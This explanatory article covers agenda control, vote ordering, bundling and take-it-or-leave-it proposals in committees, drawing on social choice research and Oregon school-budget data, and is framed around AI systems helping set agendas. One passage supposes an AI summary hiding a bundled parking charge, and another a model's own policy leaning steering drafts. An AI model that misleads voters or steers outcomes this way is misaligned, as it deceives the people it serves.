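# How AI can influence committees and legislatures through agendas and bundled proposals

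## How can the order and packaging of votes change what a group decides?

Committees, councils and legislatures mostly decide by majority vote, one question at a time. If there are only two options, the one that more members want wins. But with three or more, someone has to turn the choice into a series of votes, and how they do it can change the decision even if the members and their wishes stay the same. A group's agenda is the set of proposals it votes on, together with their order and form. The agenda setter is whoever chooses the proposals, their order or their packaging, and can be a chair, a clerk, the drafter of a bill or an AI system. Agenda control is the power to affect an outcome by setting the agenda, without changing anyone's preferences or votes.

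Social choice theory, the mathematical study of group decisions, has examined how agendas affect outcomes since the mid-twentieth century. Plott and Levine (1978), in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, took up the question when they had a chance to shape the agenda for a single meeting at which their flying club would choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote. They concluded that controlling the agenda is sometimes enough to control the decision, though they did not yet know how wide a range of cases this covered.

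Language models can do much of an agenda setter's work. They can write proposals, sort them into packages and help work out a voting order. *Agora* (2026) cites McKinney's list of eleven possible uses of AI in citizens' assemblies, which range from helping to set the agenda to writing the group's consensus statements.

### Majorities that run in a circle

Suppose a council of three has to decide what to do with a vacant plot. Option A is a clinic, option B is a library, and option C is to leave the plot empty. C is also the default option, meaning what stays in force if the proposal being voted on fails. The three members rank the options like this, best first:

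- Voter 1: A, B, C
- Voter 2: B, C, A
- Voter 3: C, A, B

Voters 1 and 3 prefer the clinic (A) to the library (B), voters 1 and 2 prefer the library to the empty plot (C), and voters 2 and 3 prefer the empty plot to the clinic. This pattern, in which every option loses to another by majority vote, is called a majority cycle. Each member's own ranking is consistent, but whatever the council decides, two of its three members would have preferred the same alternative.

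A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Where one exists, it has a strong claim to be what the majority wants. The council has no Condorcet winner, so its members' preferences alone cannot settle the matter.

Under the amendment procedure, members vote on two options at a time, and the winner of each vote goes up against the next option. This example assumes for now that everyone votes sincerely, meaning that they choose the option they prefer in each vote without looking ahead. If the council starts with the clinic against the library, the clinic wins 2–1 but then loses 2–1 to the empty plot, so nothing gets built. If it starts with the library against the empty plot, the library wins and then loses to the clinic. If it starts with the empty plot against the clinic, the empty plot wins and then loses to the library. Whichever option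 enters last wins, because only one rival can beat it in this cycle and the first vote has eliminated that rival.

This can happen without anyone planning it. *Parliamentary Voting Procedures* (Bredereck, Chen and colleagues, 2015) notes that the order in a real parliament may be set by the speaker, the government, the sequence in which members submitted their motions, or a rule of thumb such as taking the status quo last. In the council, that neutral-sounding rule of thumb leaves the plot empty, although two of the three members would have preferred a library.

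### Taking options one at a time

Many parliaments use the successive procedure instead of voting on pairs. Members accept or reject the options one at a time, and the first option to win a majority is adopted. A sincere voter accepts an option only if she prefers it to every option still to come. If the clinic comes first, only voter 1 accepts it, so it is eliminated, and the library then beats the empty plot. Whichever option comes first is eliminated in the same way, and the winner is the one option that it would have beaten in a pairwise vote.

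The successive procedure can also defeat a Condorcet winner, which the amendment procedure with sincere voting never does. Bredereck and colleagues give an example with three voters. One ranks the options X, Y, Z, another ranks them Y, X, Z, and the last ranks them Z, X, Y. X beats Y and X beats Z, so X is the Condorcet winner. But only one voter ranks X first, so if X comes up first it fails, and Y goes on to win. X wins only if it comes up second or third.

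Yang (2025), in *On the Parameterized Complexity of Controlling Amendment and Successive Winners*, restates a general result that any option that can win under the amendment procedure with some voting order can also win under the successive procedure with some order. In that sense, the successive procedure is more open to agenda control. Bredereck and colleagues list Germany, France, Italy, Spain and about a dozen other European countries as using the successive procedure, and the US Congress and the parliaments of the United Kingdom, Finland, Sweden and Switzerland as using the amendment procedure.

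An agenda setter who can write new options has far more opportunities like the council's than one who can only reorder existing options. A theorem that Richard McKelvey published in 1976 shows that cycles are close to unavoidable when policies can vary along several dimensions. When Bredereck and colleagues tested real-world voting data, they found that changing the order of votes could very rarely make a chosen option win. These results are compatible because the theorem covers every policy that someone could propose, while the test changed only the order of a fixed list of options.

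### Members who look ahead

Sincere voting is a strong assumption about politicians. They may instead use sophisticated voting, which means choosing at each step based on the final outcome it would lead to. In the council example, suppose the first vote is between the clinic and the library, and the winner then faces the empty plot. Voter 1 likes the clinic best, but can see that it would lose to the empty plot, which voter 1 likes least. The library would beat the empty plot. The first vote is therefore effectively a choice between the empty plot and the library, so voters 1 and 2 both vote for the library.

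Under the successive procedure, looking ahead leads voters to accept the first option, which they would otherwise reject. If the clinic comes first, everyone can see that rejecting it leads to the library. Voter 3 would prefer an empty plot but cannot get one, and prefers the clinic to the library, so voters 1 and 3 accept the clinic.

| Agenda | Winner under sincere voting | Winner under sophisticated voting |
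|---|---|---|
| Amendment: A against B, then C | C | B |
| Amendment: B against C, then A | A | C |
| Amendment: C against A, then B | B | A |
| Successive: A first | B | A |
| Successive: B first | C | B |
| Successive: C first | A | C |

Even when members look ahead, the agenda setter can still get any of the three options by choosing the right order, since each column contains all three. But the agenda setter must correctly guess how the members will vote. A chair who wants the plot left empty, and puts that option last because he believes everyone will vote sincerely, will get a library if they look ahead instead.

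With more options, strategic voting usually weakens the agenda setter's influence. *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* (Ordeshook and Schwartz, 1987) reports that, in the theory of the day, an agenda setter had near-dictatorial influence over sincere voters and considerably less over strategic ones. Ordeshook and Schwartz objected that the theory considered only amendment agendas, while Congress and its committees often use other kinds. When they allowed every form of agenda that common parliamentary practice permits, the setter's influence grew again, even over strategic voters. Bredereck and colleagues cite mixed evidence on whether real legislators vote strategically. One study found strategic voting in the US Congress, and another found that successful insincere voting was very rare in the Norwegian parliament.

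### Writing, ordering and combining

An AI system that helps a group decide may have any of three powers, and it can have one without the others.

Whoever writes the proposals determines which options exist. A drafter who wants the library can leave the clinic unwritten, and the library then beats the empty plot 2–1 without any manipulation of the voting order. A drafter who wants the plot left empty can get that result by writing up only the clinic. Yang treats this as a separate form of control and models someone who decides which motions and bills are eligible for the agenda as adding or deleting candidates. This is probably the hardest of these powers to notice from outside, because outsiders can read a voting order but have no record of a proposal that nobody wrote.

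The council example turns on the order of votes, which can matter even when the proposals do not compete with one another. In a laboratory experiment, Fischbacher and Schudy (*Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*) had committees vote on a known series of yes-or-no proposals. In some committees, a chair chose the order. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals, so chairs arranged the order to suit themselves. The other members did little to punish them, because chairs returned favours more often than ordinary members did.

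Bundling means putting several separate questions to a single yes-or-no vote. If the library and a new parking charge come before the council as one ordinance, a member who wants the library but dislikes the charge can't vote on them separately and has to weigh one against the other. As a result, measures that would each fail alone can pass together.

Members often have no time to read a long text, so they may rely on an AI system's summary instead. If the ordinance contains the parking charge but the summary leaves it out, members who vote yes approve a bundle without knowing that it is one. Their preferences haven't changed, but they are mistaken about what their vote will do. A misleading summary therefore falls somewhere between agenda control and plain deception.

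### Where the influence comes from

When an AI system helps set the agenda and the outcome shifts, the cause may be a person using the system to steer the vote. For example, a chair might ask a model which order would get the library approved and then adopt that order. The cause may also be a leaning in the model itself, such as a tendency to draft one sort of policy more readily than another when nobody has asked for it. Or the shift may be an unintended effect of the system's drafts or defaults. Software that lists motions in the order they arrived, or combines small items into one omnibus vote to save time, favours some outcomes over others even when nobody intends it and no model has a leaning that way.

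*Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment in which AI agents spoke for personas with stated preferences and had to settle on one group budget. A persona's influence was the similarity between its own budget and the final one. Personas gained influence when they instructed their agents to write at greater length, cooperate less or make their demands in numbers. Agents that spoke later in the conversation also had more influence. Agents running on Claude Opus 5 had more influence than those on any of the four other models, and agents on Mistral Large had less. The agents negotiated rather than voting in sequence, so the experiment did not directly test voting order. The gap between models is not evidence of a political leaning either, since the stronger model was better at getting its persona's wishes adopted, whatever they were. But the choice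 of model, which an office might treat as a purchasing decision, can affect who gets their way.

### Heresthetic

Most research on AI influence looks at persuasion. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines persuasion as any influence aimed at changing a person's belief or behaviour, and manipulation as persuasion that bypasses a person's capacity to reason. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) counts an attempt as successful if opinions shift significantly, and reports success rates of about 82% to 99% for models such as GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. A measure like that would not detect agenda control, because the three council members hold the same opinions before and after the vote, whichever order the chair picks.

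The political scientist William Riker coined the term heresthetic, from the Greek for choosing, to describe winning in this way. In *The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making*, Riker (1984) distinguished it from rhetoric, which converts people by argument, while heresthetic structures the situation so that they go along willingly. Riker (1991) held that conviction in heresthetic is "at best secondary or not involved at all." The term covers more than agenda control. Bueno de Mesquita and Shepsle's memoir, *William Harrison Riker*, describes it as manipulating the structure of issues for political advantage, and Riker's own examples include strategic voting and inventing new alternatives.

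His main case is the US Constitutional Convention's long argument in 1787 over how to choose a president. The delegates first favoured election by the national legislature, by eight states to two. Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania and his allies wanted a president independent of the legislature but lacked the votes. On 17 July the delegates were due to consider the seven-year term and then a ban on serving twice. Morris seconded a motion to postpone the discussion of the term, so the ban came up first, and the Convention struck it out, 6–4. James McClurg of Virginia then moved, again with Morris seconding, to replace the seven years with tenure during "good behavior", in effect for life.

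That motion lost, 4–6, but it was probably never meant to win. It confronted the delegates with three awkward options for a president elected by the legislature: bar him from a second term, let him scheme for re-election, or let him serve for life like a monarch. Two days later they reopened the question, and near the end of the summer they rejected election by the legislature and adopted an electoral college. Riker thinks the reversed order was essential, because if a long term had already been settled, the Convention would almost certainly have kept the ban. He also works out that at least six delegates must have voted for McClurg's motion against their real opinions, which is called sophisticated voting.

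The story has limits as evidence. Riker admits that he suspects Morris of planning the sequence "without chance of verification", and the delegates' speeches all summer about "intrigue" in the legislature also changed some minds. Laboratory work can better separate the effect of the sequence from the effect of persuasion. In *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, Plott and Merlob studied a designer who could use subcommittees, chairpersons and voting rules to pull a group's decision towards the designer's own preferences. Their theoretical model predicted the groups' choices accurately, and the participants thought the procedure was fair.

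## How much can someone win by choosing the order of votes?

The council with the vacant plot had only three options, and its chair could get any of them. Most decisions have more options, because a budget has many lines, an ordinance has many clauses, and anyone entitled to move an amendment can add an option that nobody had thought of. Theorists have studied for about fifty years how far an agenda setter can move a majority in such cases, and their answers range from almost anywhere to hardly at all. They disagree mostly because they make different assumptions about whether the members look ahead and whether the setter has to announce the whole agenda before the first vote.

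### Leading sincere voters along a chain

An agenda setter has the least power over the result when members disagree about a single number. Suppose they are setting one budget line, and each member has a favourite amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it. The median member's favourite is then a Condorcet winner, meaning it beats every other amount in a head-to-head vote. It beats any higher amount with the votes of the median member and everyone who wants less, and any lower amount with the votes of the median member and everyone who wants more. This is Duncan Black's median voter theorem. Under the amendment procedure, sincere voters will therefore choose the median amount whatever order the chair puts the options in.

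That protection usually disappears when members decide two numbers. Suppose the council decides how much to add to the library's budget and how much to add to the clinic's, in thousands of dollars, with minus signs for cuts. One member, a saver, wants no change to either. A library supporter wants 10 more for the library and no change for the clinic, and a clinic supporter wants the reverse. Each judges a budget by its straight-line distance from her favourite. The default option adds 3 to each service. The chair, who alone can make proposals, puts four amendments to a vote one at a time, and the members vote sincerely. The table gives each member's distance from her favourite, so lower is better.

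| Proposal (library, clinic) | Saver | Library supporter | Clinic supporter | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Default: +3, +3 | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| First: +6, +6 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | Both supporters |
| Second: +6, −5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | Saver, library supporter |
| Third: +14, +4 | 14.6 | 5.7 | 15.2 | Both supporters |
| Fourth: −13, +4 | 13.6 | 23.3 | 14.3 | Saver, clinic supporter |

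Every amendment passes 2–1, yet the final budget cuts the library by 13, and all three members like it less than the default they started from. Even the clinic supporter, who voted for it, ends up nearly twice as far from what she wanted as she was under the default.

Richard McKelvey proved in 1976 that such chains are the normal case. If members prefer policies closer to their own ideal and there is no Condorcet winner, a sequence of majority votes leads from any policy to any other. Norman Schofield extended the result in 1978 to a wider class of smooth preferences, and gave conditions under which policy can move along a continuous path where each point beats those behind it. Jeffrey Banks later found and corrected errors in some of Schofield's proofs. In *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979), McKelvey showed that members' preferences need only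 be continuous, with no two members' preferences coinciding locally. He concluded that, under these conditions, someone can generally design an agenda that arrives at virtually any policy, including one that every member likes less than some alternative.

Political scientists call these results the chaos theorems, which overstates what they prove. They show that a chain of votes exists, but not how long it is, who would find it (software can do the search), or why a majority would go along with it. The clinic supporter votes for the first amendment, then sees the second one cut the clinic. After a few meetings like that, she would start asking what comes next. The chair must also be able to close the debate after the fourth vote, because otherwise anyone could propose the original budget again and win unanimously.

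### What foresight prevents

Suppose instead that the members look ahead, and that the chair has published the full list of amendments in advance. *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* (Shepsle and Weingast, conference paper 1981, journal article 1984) shows that under the amendment procedure with a fixed agenda, the setter can get only options that the default does not cover. Nicholas Miller defined covering in 1980. Say that one option beats another if a majority prefers it. Then option x covers option y if x beats y and every option that beats x also beats y.

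An option is not covered by the default if it beats the default outright or beats a third option that does. A setter can therefore lead sophisticated voters at most two steps from the default, but can take sincere voters along a chain of any length.

In the two-link case, the chair puts the option she wants first and the stepping stone second. Suppose she wants the budget that adds 6 to the library and cuts 5 from the clinic, which would lose to the default in a straight vote. She proposes it first and announces that the next amendment will add 6 to each service. Members can see that if they reject the first proposal, the second will beat the default, and that if they accept the first, it will survive the second vote. They are therefore choosing between the two amendments, and the saver and the library supporter both prefer the one that cuts the clinic. That amendment becomes the budget,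 although two of the three members would rather have kept the default.

However, the votes can no longer end at the last budget in the chain, which cuts the library by 13. Everyone prefers the default to that budget, so any proposal that beats the default must also beat that budget, which means the default covers it. In the vacant-plot example, no option covers any other, so looking ahead did not protect those council members.

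McKelvey found in 1986 that, with a fixed agenda and several policy dimensions, the two-link limit often lets the setter reach only policies near the default. The distance she can move policy shrinks towards zero as the members' favourite policies converge. Banks (1985), in *Sophisticated voting outcomes and agenda control*, derived the exact conditions for an option to win among sophisticated voters under the amendment procedure. He showed that the limit is even tighter in some cases, because some options that no other option covers can still fail to win.

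All of this depends on the amendment procedure. Under the successive procedure, where the first option to win a majority is final, a setter with a fixed agenda can use a chain of any length, even if everyone looks ahead, by listing it backwards. In the budget example, she would put the 13-point library cut first, then the third, second and first amendments from the table, and the default last. A majority would accept each proposal if the council reached it, because they prefer it to what they would otherwise end up with. So the opening vote is between the library cut and the third amendment, and the saver and the clinic supporter vote for the cut. At its first vote, and with perfect foresight, the council adopts a budget that every member likes less than the default. This fits the finding in *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes* that the setter has more influence when agendas other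 than amendment agendas are allowed.

### Choosing each proposal after the last vote

Chairs usually decide what to bring up next after seeing how the last vote went, rather than publishing every proposal in advance and sticking to the list. A chair who can adapt can exploit the result of the last vote, but she cannot credibly threaten to make a proposal that she would not want to make when the time came. In *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature*, Ali, Bernheim and colleagues (2023) worked out whether the advantage of adapting outweighs the loss of credible threats.

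In the model, one agenda setter, who does not vote, makes all the proposals over a limited number of rounds. In each round, she proposes a policy, the members vote on it against the current default, and the winner becomes the default for the next round. The winner of the last vote becomes the final policy. All the members look ahead, and nobody can make binding promises.

Their main example has four policies, w, x, y and z. The setter ranks them in that order, with w the best. The default is z, her least favourite. Three voters rank the policies like this, best first:

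- Voter 1: z, w, x, y
- Voter 2: x, y, z, w
- Voter 3: y, z, w, x

A majority prefers y to z, x to y, and w to x, so with sincere voters the setter can propose y, then x, then w, and get her favourite. If she announces the same list to voters who look ahead, they stop at y, because accepting x would lead to w, and a majority prefers y to w. Her best fixed agenda is to propose x first and y second. Rejecting x would lead to y, so voters 1 and 2, who prefer x to y, accept x. She can't get w, because z covers it.

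She can now choose each proposal as she goes. We reason backwards from the last round, a method called backward induction. The table shows where the group will end up, depending on what is in force and how many rounds remain.

| In force now | One round left | Two rounds left | Three rounds left |
|---|---|---|---|
| z | y | x | w |
| y | x | w | w |
| x | w | w | w |
| w | w | w | w |

With one round left, the setter proposes the policy she likes best among those that beat the current default. If the default is z, only y beats it, so the outcome is y. If the default is y, only x beats it, so the outcome is x. If the default is x, both w and z beat it, and she proposes w because she prefers it to z.

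With two rounds left and z in force, the members know that if they reject her proposal, z will stay in force for the last round and the group will end up with y. If she proposes y and they accept it, the last round will lead to x. A majority prefers x to y, so her proposal passes and the group ends up with x. If y is in force with two rounds left, the same reasoning shows that she can lead the group to w.

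With three rounds left and z in force, she again proposes y. If the voters reject it, z stays in force with two rounds left, which leads to x. If they accept it, y takes effect instead, which leads to w. Voters 1 and 3 prefer w to x, so y passes. She then proposes x in the second round and w in the third, and voters 1 and 3 provide the majority each time.

The result is stark because all three voters prefer z, the policy they had at the start, to w. They would keep z if they could bind themselves to reject every proposal. But voters 2 and 3 would choose y over z in the last round, so any agreement to hold out would collapse, and everyone can foresee this from the beginning. Ali and colleagues leave open how much organised voting blocs would weaken the setter.

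The same proposals would also have worked on sincere voters, so the setter gets w whether or not members look ahead, though Ali and colleagues have not settled what happens when members look ahead only partly. In the vacant-plot example, by contrast, a chair who misjudged whether members looked ahead could end up with the wrong outcome. The model also has equilibria in which the setter proposes w in the first round and members accept it at once because they know what would happen if they refused, so an outsider would see the manipulation only as one proposal and one majority vote.

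### When the setter gets everything

The example works because the decision is what Ali and colleagues call manipulable, meaning that for every policy other than the setter's favourite, there is an alternative that both she and a majority strictly prefer. Their main theorem assumes a finite list of options and no ties in anyone's ranking. Under those conditions, a setter with enough rounds gets her favourite from every possible default if and only if the decision is manipulable. One fewer round than the number of options is always enough, so four options need at most three rounds.

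In the vacant plot example, whether the condition holds depends on the chair's ranking. The majority prefers the clinic to the library, the library to the empty plot, and the empty plot to the clinic, and the plot stays empty by default. A non-voting chair who ranks the clinic first, the library second and the empty plot last can always find an improvement that a majority will support, so she gets the clinic in two rounds. If she instead ranks the clinic first, the empty plot second and the library last, she is stuck with the empty plot however many rounds she has, because only the library can beat it and she likes the library less.

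That second chair would do better if she could commit to a fixed agenda. If the agenda put the clinic first and the library next, members would accept the clinic, because rejecting it would get them the library. When she chooses as she goes, she can't credibly threaten them with the library, because once they had rejected the clinic, she would leave the plot as it was. Requiring a chair to publish the agenda in advance can therefore increase her power as well as reduce it.

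These results differ in which chains of majority votes a setter can use:

| Voters | Agenda | What the setter can reach from the default |
|---|---|---|
| Sincere | Fixed, amendment procedure | The end of any chain |
| Sophisticated | Fixed, amendment procedure | The end of a chain of at most two links |
| Sophisticated | Fixed, successive procedure | The end of any chain |
| Sophisticated | Chosen after each vote | The end of a chain in which every link is her favourite among the options that beat the one before |

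The condition in the last row is often a severe restriction when the list of options is short. When policies vary continuously, whether it holds depends on the number of separate issues. With one issue, the setter cannot get a majority to replace any policy between her favourite and the median member's with one she likes better, so the condition fails unless the two favourites coincide. With two issues, it fails whenever her favourite lies outside the area enclosed by the members' favourites. With three or more, Ali and colleagues prove that it almost always holds if everyone judges policies by their distance from their own favourite. In the three-issue case, it holds whenever no four people's favourites, counting the setter's, lie in the same plane. With more issues, this must be true for every set of three issues.

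The intuition behind the proof is that any policy other than the setter's favourite can be changed slightly in ways that move it neither towards her favourite nor away from it. In three dimensions, these sideways changes form a plane, and they leave her only very slightly worse off. Because the members want different things, a majority will prefer some sideways change. The setter then tilts that change slightly towards her own favourite. Her gain from the tilt outweighs the tiny sideways loss, and if the tilt is small enough, the majority still gains. With only two issues, there are just two sideways directions, and at some policies a majority likes neither.

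Agreement among the members does not protect them from the setter. Suppose they all want nearly the same thing, the default is already close to it, and the setter wants something very different. She could hardly move the outcome with a fixed amendment agenda, but if she can choose each proposal after the previous vote, she ends up at or very near her favourite, provided there are enough rounds. Switching from the amendment procedure to the successive one does not help the members either, because Ali and colleagues show that the difference between the two disappears once the setter no longer has to fix the agenda in advance. A setter who faces only one or two issues may be able to create the condition that gives her this power by adding another issue, or money to share out.

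The theorem assumes that only the setter can make proposals, so no member can put forward a counter-amendment. It also assumes that the setter and the members can all work out how everyone else will vote. The number of rounds that guarantees the result may be large when policies vary continuously, although dividing a sum of money by simple majority takes only three.

### The last round

The backward reasoning needs a last round, in which the setter makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer and the members know she can't revise it. If the group could reconsider forever, no offer would be final, and in the four-policy example the setter could move the policy only from z to y. Many decisions do have a deadline. For example, a legislature can't go on negotiating a year's budget after the year is over.

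Ali and colleagues point out that the result holds even if members do not know the end date at the start, as long as they learn it while enough rounds remain. Three rounds' notice is enough when members are dividing money by majority vote. The setter does at least as well with several rounds as with one, and at least as well with one as with an endless process. She often does strictly better, so she has a reason to create a deadline where none exists. She might declare a crisis, or attach her proposal to something that already has a date, such as raising the limit on government debt.

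### Why legislatures look stable

Legislatures mostly don't make the large policy swings that might be expected if agenda setters were this powerful and each new chair could take the budget anywhere. When Bredereck and colleagues examined real voting data, they found that reordering a fixed list of options could very rarely change the winner.

One explanation is that legislatures' rules break large questions into small ones. In *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, Shepsle (1979) answered McKelvey by considering groups that vote on one dimension at a time. This rule makes the two-line budget stable. The median member wants no change for the library or the clinic, so neither budget moves. But two of the three members would rather add 3 to both, and they would pass that change if the rule allowed a joint proposal. The rule creates stability by preventing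 votes on some proposals, which is itself a form of agenda control. Riker also explained stability through constraints, in which he included culture and ideology as well as institutions.

Another explanation is that majority rule tends to produce central outcomes even without special rules. *Limits on Agenda Control*, by Feld, Grofman and Miller, accepts the chaos theorems but shows that an agenda setter can move a group towards the middle of its members' favourite options much more easily than away from it. The same is true in the budget example, where the chair needed four carefully chosen votes to get from the default to the large library cut, but a single unanimous vote would undo all of them. The paper concludes that plausible agendas will probably end somewhere central.

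Research on the uncovered set, the options that no other option covers, supports a similar view. In his 1986 paper, *Covering, Dominance, and Institution-Free Properties of Social Choice*, McKelvey showed that this set contains the outcomes of three different processes: two candidates competing for a large electorate, members of a small committee cooperating, and legislators voting strategically on an agenda that arises from their own behaviour. The choice of institution may therefore matter less than the chaos theorems had suggested. *Uncovered set and applications* (2017), a handbook chapter on real legislatures, uses the outcomes that majority rule allows as a baseline for judging the effects of agenda-setting, bargaining and parties.

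Dutta and colleagues modelled how agendas form and also found that outcomes are much more predictable than chaos would imply. If there is a Condorcet winner and the voting rule always picks it when it is on the agenda, then every equilibrium agenda includes it.

These replies are persuasive against the claim that a chair can lead sincere voters to any outcome, but weaker against Ali and colleagues. In their model, the group ends at the chair's favourite policy whatever the default was, so policy would stay the same for as long as the same person held the chair. An outside observer would therefore see stable policy whether a legislature had settled on its members' median or on the chair's favourite. The observer could tell the two apart by looking at what changes when someone else becomes chair.

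### Chairs in Congress and a flying club

Berry and Fowler used roughly this method to study the US Congress in *Cardinals or Clerics?* (2016), combining decades of data on federal spending and committee posts to compare the same members before and after they gained a post. Comparing different members can mislead. In the 110th and 111th Congresses, senators on the Appropriations Committee, which allots federal money, secured twice as much in earmarks (funds for particular projects) as other senators. But senators who were about to join the committee were already securing just as much. When Berry and Fowler tracked members over time, they found that ordinary committee seats had little effect on the money that reached members' constituents. Even a seat on the Agriculture Committee brought them no extra agricultural spending.

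By contrast, *The power of committee chairs* reports that a member who became chair of an Appropriations subcommittee got far more spending in that subcommittee's field, at the expense of its ordinary members. The same researchers' follow-up, *Congressional committees, legislative influence, and the hegemony of chairs* (2018), examined three other signs of influence: how far members' own bills progressed, how much money donors gave them, and how much clients paid lobbyists who had once worked for them. Becoming a chair raised a member's influence significantly, while the effects of an ordinary seat were typically small. Members' scores for moving their bills forward stayed fairly flat before they became chairs, jumped when they took over, and stayed high while they held the post. Some donors began giving more shortly before a member became chair.

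Berry and Fowler connect this to theories of agenda control, and it is what we would expect if those theories were right. It is not a clean test of them, because a committee chair not only schedules and blocks hearings but also hires and fires most of the staff and runs the meetings, and the studies can't separate the effect of ordering votes from the rest. They also measure how much more chairs get than other members, which falls well short of showing that chairs get their favourite policy. The difference between chairs and ordinary members may also be smaller than it looks. On the Niskanen Center's podcast *Do Congressional Committees Still Make Policy?*, the political scientist Leah Rosenstiel reported that committee members still change policy to benefit their states.

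The flying club comes closer to isolating the effect of the agenda. As Plott and Levine describe in *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions*, earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, and members held strong and conflicting opinions about those that remained. A meeting can't compare that many fleets pair by pair, since 300 fleets make 44,850 pairs. Someone therefore has to reduce the choice to a handful of questions, and whoever does so controls which fleets are compared with each other.

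A single meeting cannot show what the club would have bought under a different agenda, and Plott and Levine were members with their own preferences about the fleet. Laboratory committees can deal with both problems because an experimenter can give similar groups the same preferences and vary only the agenda. Levine and Plott ran such committees too, but they had not yet identified the exact principles behind the agenda's influence. Without knowing those principles, it is hard to choose a remedy. Warning members about the next vote should help if agendas work because members fail to look ahead, but it would change nothing if members already look ahead and the setter still wins, as in the four-policy example.

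## How much can someone win by writing the only proposal?

When a group votes on a single number, a chair gains nothing by reordering the amendments, because the median member's favourite amount beats every other. But that amount can win only if someone proposes it. A drafter who writes the only proposal can leave it out, and members must then choose between her figure and the default.

*Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models this situation for local budgets. A school superintendent or a highway department writes a spending plan, residents vote yes or no, and the law fixes what happens if they vote no. The drafter has a monopoly on proposals, so voters can't hold out for a better offer from someone else. The model assumes that the drafter wants the largest budget she can get, but her motive can be sincere. A superintendent,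 for example, may believe that the schools need the money.

### A take-it-or-leave-it offer in numbers

Suppose three council members are setting the library's budget. Their favourite amounts are $30,000, $50,000 and $90,000, and each likes a budget less the further it is from her favourite. The library's director wants $100,000 and has no vote, but only she can write a proposal. If the council rejects her proposal, the library gets the default of $20,000.

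A member votes yes if the proposal is closer to her favourite than the default is. A proposal above the default therefore passes if the median member's favourite is above the halfway point between the proposal and the default. If the median favourite is m and the default is q, with q below m, any figure between q and 2m − q passes. Here m is 50 and q is 20, so the upper limit is 2 × 50 − 20 = 80.

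The director proposes 79. The halfway point between that and the fallback budget of 20 is 49.5, so the members who want 50 and 90 vote yes, and the budget passes 2–1. If the director had proposed 81, only one member would have supported it. The median member ends up 29 away from the budget she wants, compared with 30 if the proposal had failed, so the director has taken nearly all the benefit of the deal.

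The table shows how the result depends on the default, for the director and for a more modest drafter who wants 65.

| Default | Result if the drafter wants 100 | Result if the drafter wants 65 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Just under 100 | 65 |
| 20 | Just under 80 | 65 |
| 40 | Just under 60 | Just under 60 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 |
| 70 | 70 | 65 |

When the default is below the median member's favourite, lowering it by 1 lets the director get 1 more, because the median member loses more by refusing. With a default of zero, the council passes 99, although even the member who wants the most would have preferred 90. If the default is at or above the median member's favourite, the director can't get more than the default. The modest drafter gains nothing from lowering the default below 35, because at 35 she already gets exactly what she wants.

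Requiring voters' approval for every dollar can therefore hurt the voters it seems to protect, because it sets the default at zero, where the drafter's threat is strongest. Romer and Rosenthal show that a large majority may be better off if officials can raise some tax without voters' approval. They made the same point about "zero-base" budgeting, a plan then before the US Congress to review each federal programme from scratch every five years. They argued that when most members wanted to keep a programme, the prospect of a zero budget could strengthen the agency that wrote the request, especially if overloaded committees stopped examining requests closely.

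The limit of 2m − q depends on members disliking a budget 10 too high exactly as much as one 10 too low. Romer and Rosenthal drop that assumption in their example of three voters deciding whether to replace a bridge. The voter whose limit matters is then not always the one in the middle, but the main result still holds. The worse the old bridge is, the more the highway department can spend on the new one. In ordinary cost-benefit analysis, the best size for a new bridge worth building does not depend on the old one's condition.

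### Oregon's school budgets

Oregon school districts provided an unusually good test. Each could raise a default amount without a vote but needed voters' approval for anything more. In Romer and Rosenthal's slightly simplified formula, the default was a base linked to the district's spending in 1916, growing by 6% a year. By 1971 a base of $1 had grown to about $25, while a base of zero was still zero. Two districts whose residents wanted the same schools could therefore have very different defaults. If the median voter decided the budget, that difference should not have affected how much the districts spent.

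Ladha, Romer and Rosenthal (1982), in *If at First You Don't Succeed*, studied 111 districts that voted on school budgets for 1971–72. The average first proposal was $957 per pupil. Allowing for income, local tax costs and the number of pupils per family, they estimated that a district needed a default budget of about $211 per pupil to keep its schools open if voters rejected the proposal. Districts just below that line proposed 14.3% more than districts just above it. The 14.3% estimate is rough, and its standard error implies a 95% interval of about 4% to 25%. In some districts, a failed vote did close the schools for several months.

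Voters' ignorance of state aid had a larger effect than the threat. The state gave districts an average of $229 per pupil, and voters behaved as if this money did not exist. They approved the amount they would have wanted in total, and the state grant was added to it, which raised proposed spending by roughly 30%. Overlooking the grant also made a no vote look more dangerous than it was, because the grant would have lifted nearly every district above the $211 line.

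So a drafter can gain from a bad default, or from one that voters wrongly believe is bad. *Monopoly Agenda Control and Asymmetric Information* (Banks, 1990) extended the model to cases where only the drafter knows for certain what will happen if the proposal fails. Voters then have to look for clues in the proposal, and the drafter takes this into account when she writes it.

Oregon districts could hold several budget votes in a year, so a rejection was rarely final. Of the 111 districts, 69 passed a budget on the first vote, 25 on the second, 13 on the third and four on the fourth. Romer and Rosenthal's *Bureaucrats Versus Voters* (1979), a follow-up to the original model, had suggested that a drafter who was unsure about turnout would propose a high budget first and lower it if it lost. But of the 42 districts that lost the first vote, only 10 cut their proposal by more than 2%. Another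 13 cut it by 2% or less, 16 proposed the same figure again and three raised it. Ladha and colleagues suggest that as closure approached, more supporters turned out and some opponents changed their votes.

Oregon's officials did not have the perfect knowledge assumed in the simplest version of the model. Ladha and colleagues calculate that asking for $50 too much per pupil would have cut the expected yes vote from 53.5% to 44.6%.

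Districts that spent little in 1916 may have differed from the others in ways the researchers could not measure. A change in the law provided a better test. From 1987 to 1990, a district whose voters rejected its budget could still spend at least as many dollars as the year before. In *The twilight of the setter?*, Corcoran, Romer and Rosenthal (2017) found that, as the model predicts, this "safety net" sharply limited officials' ability to win large budgets by threatening voters with the default.

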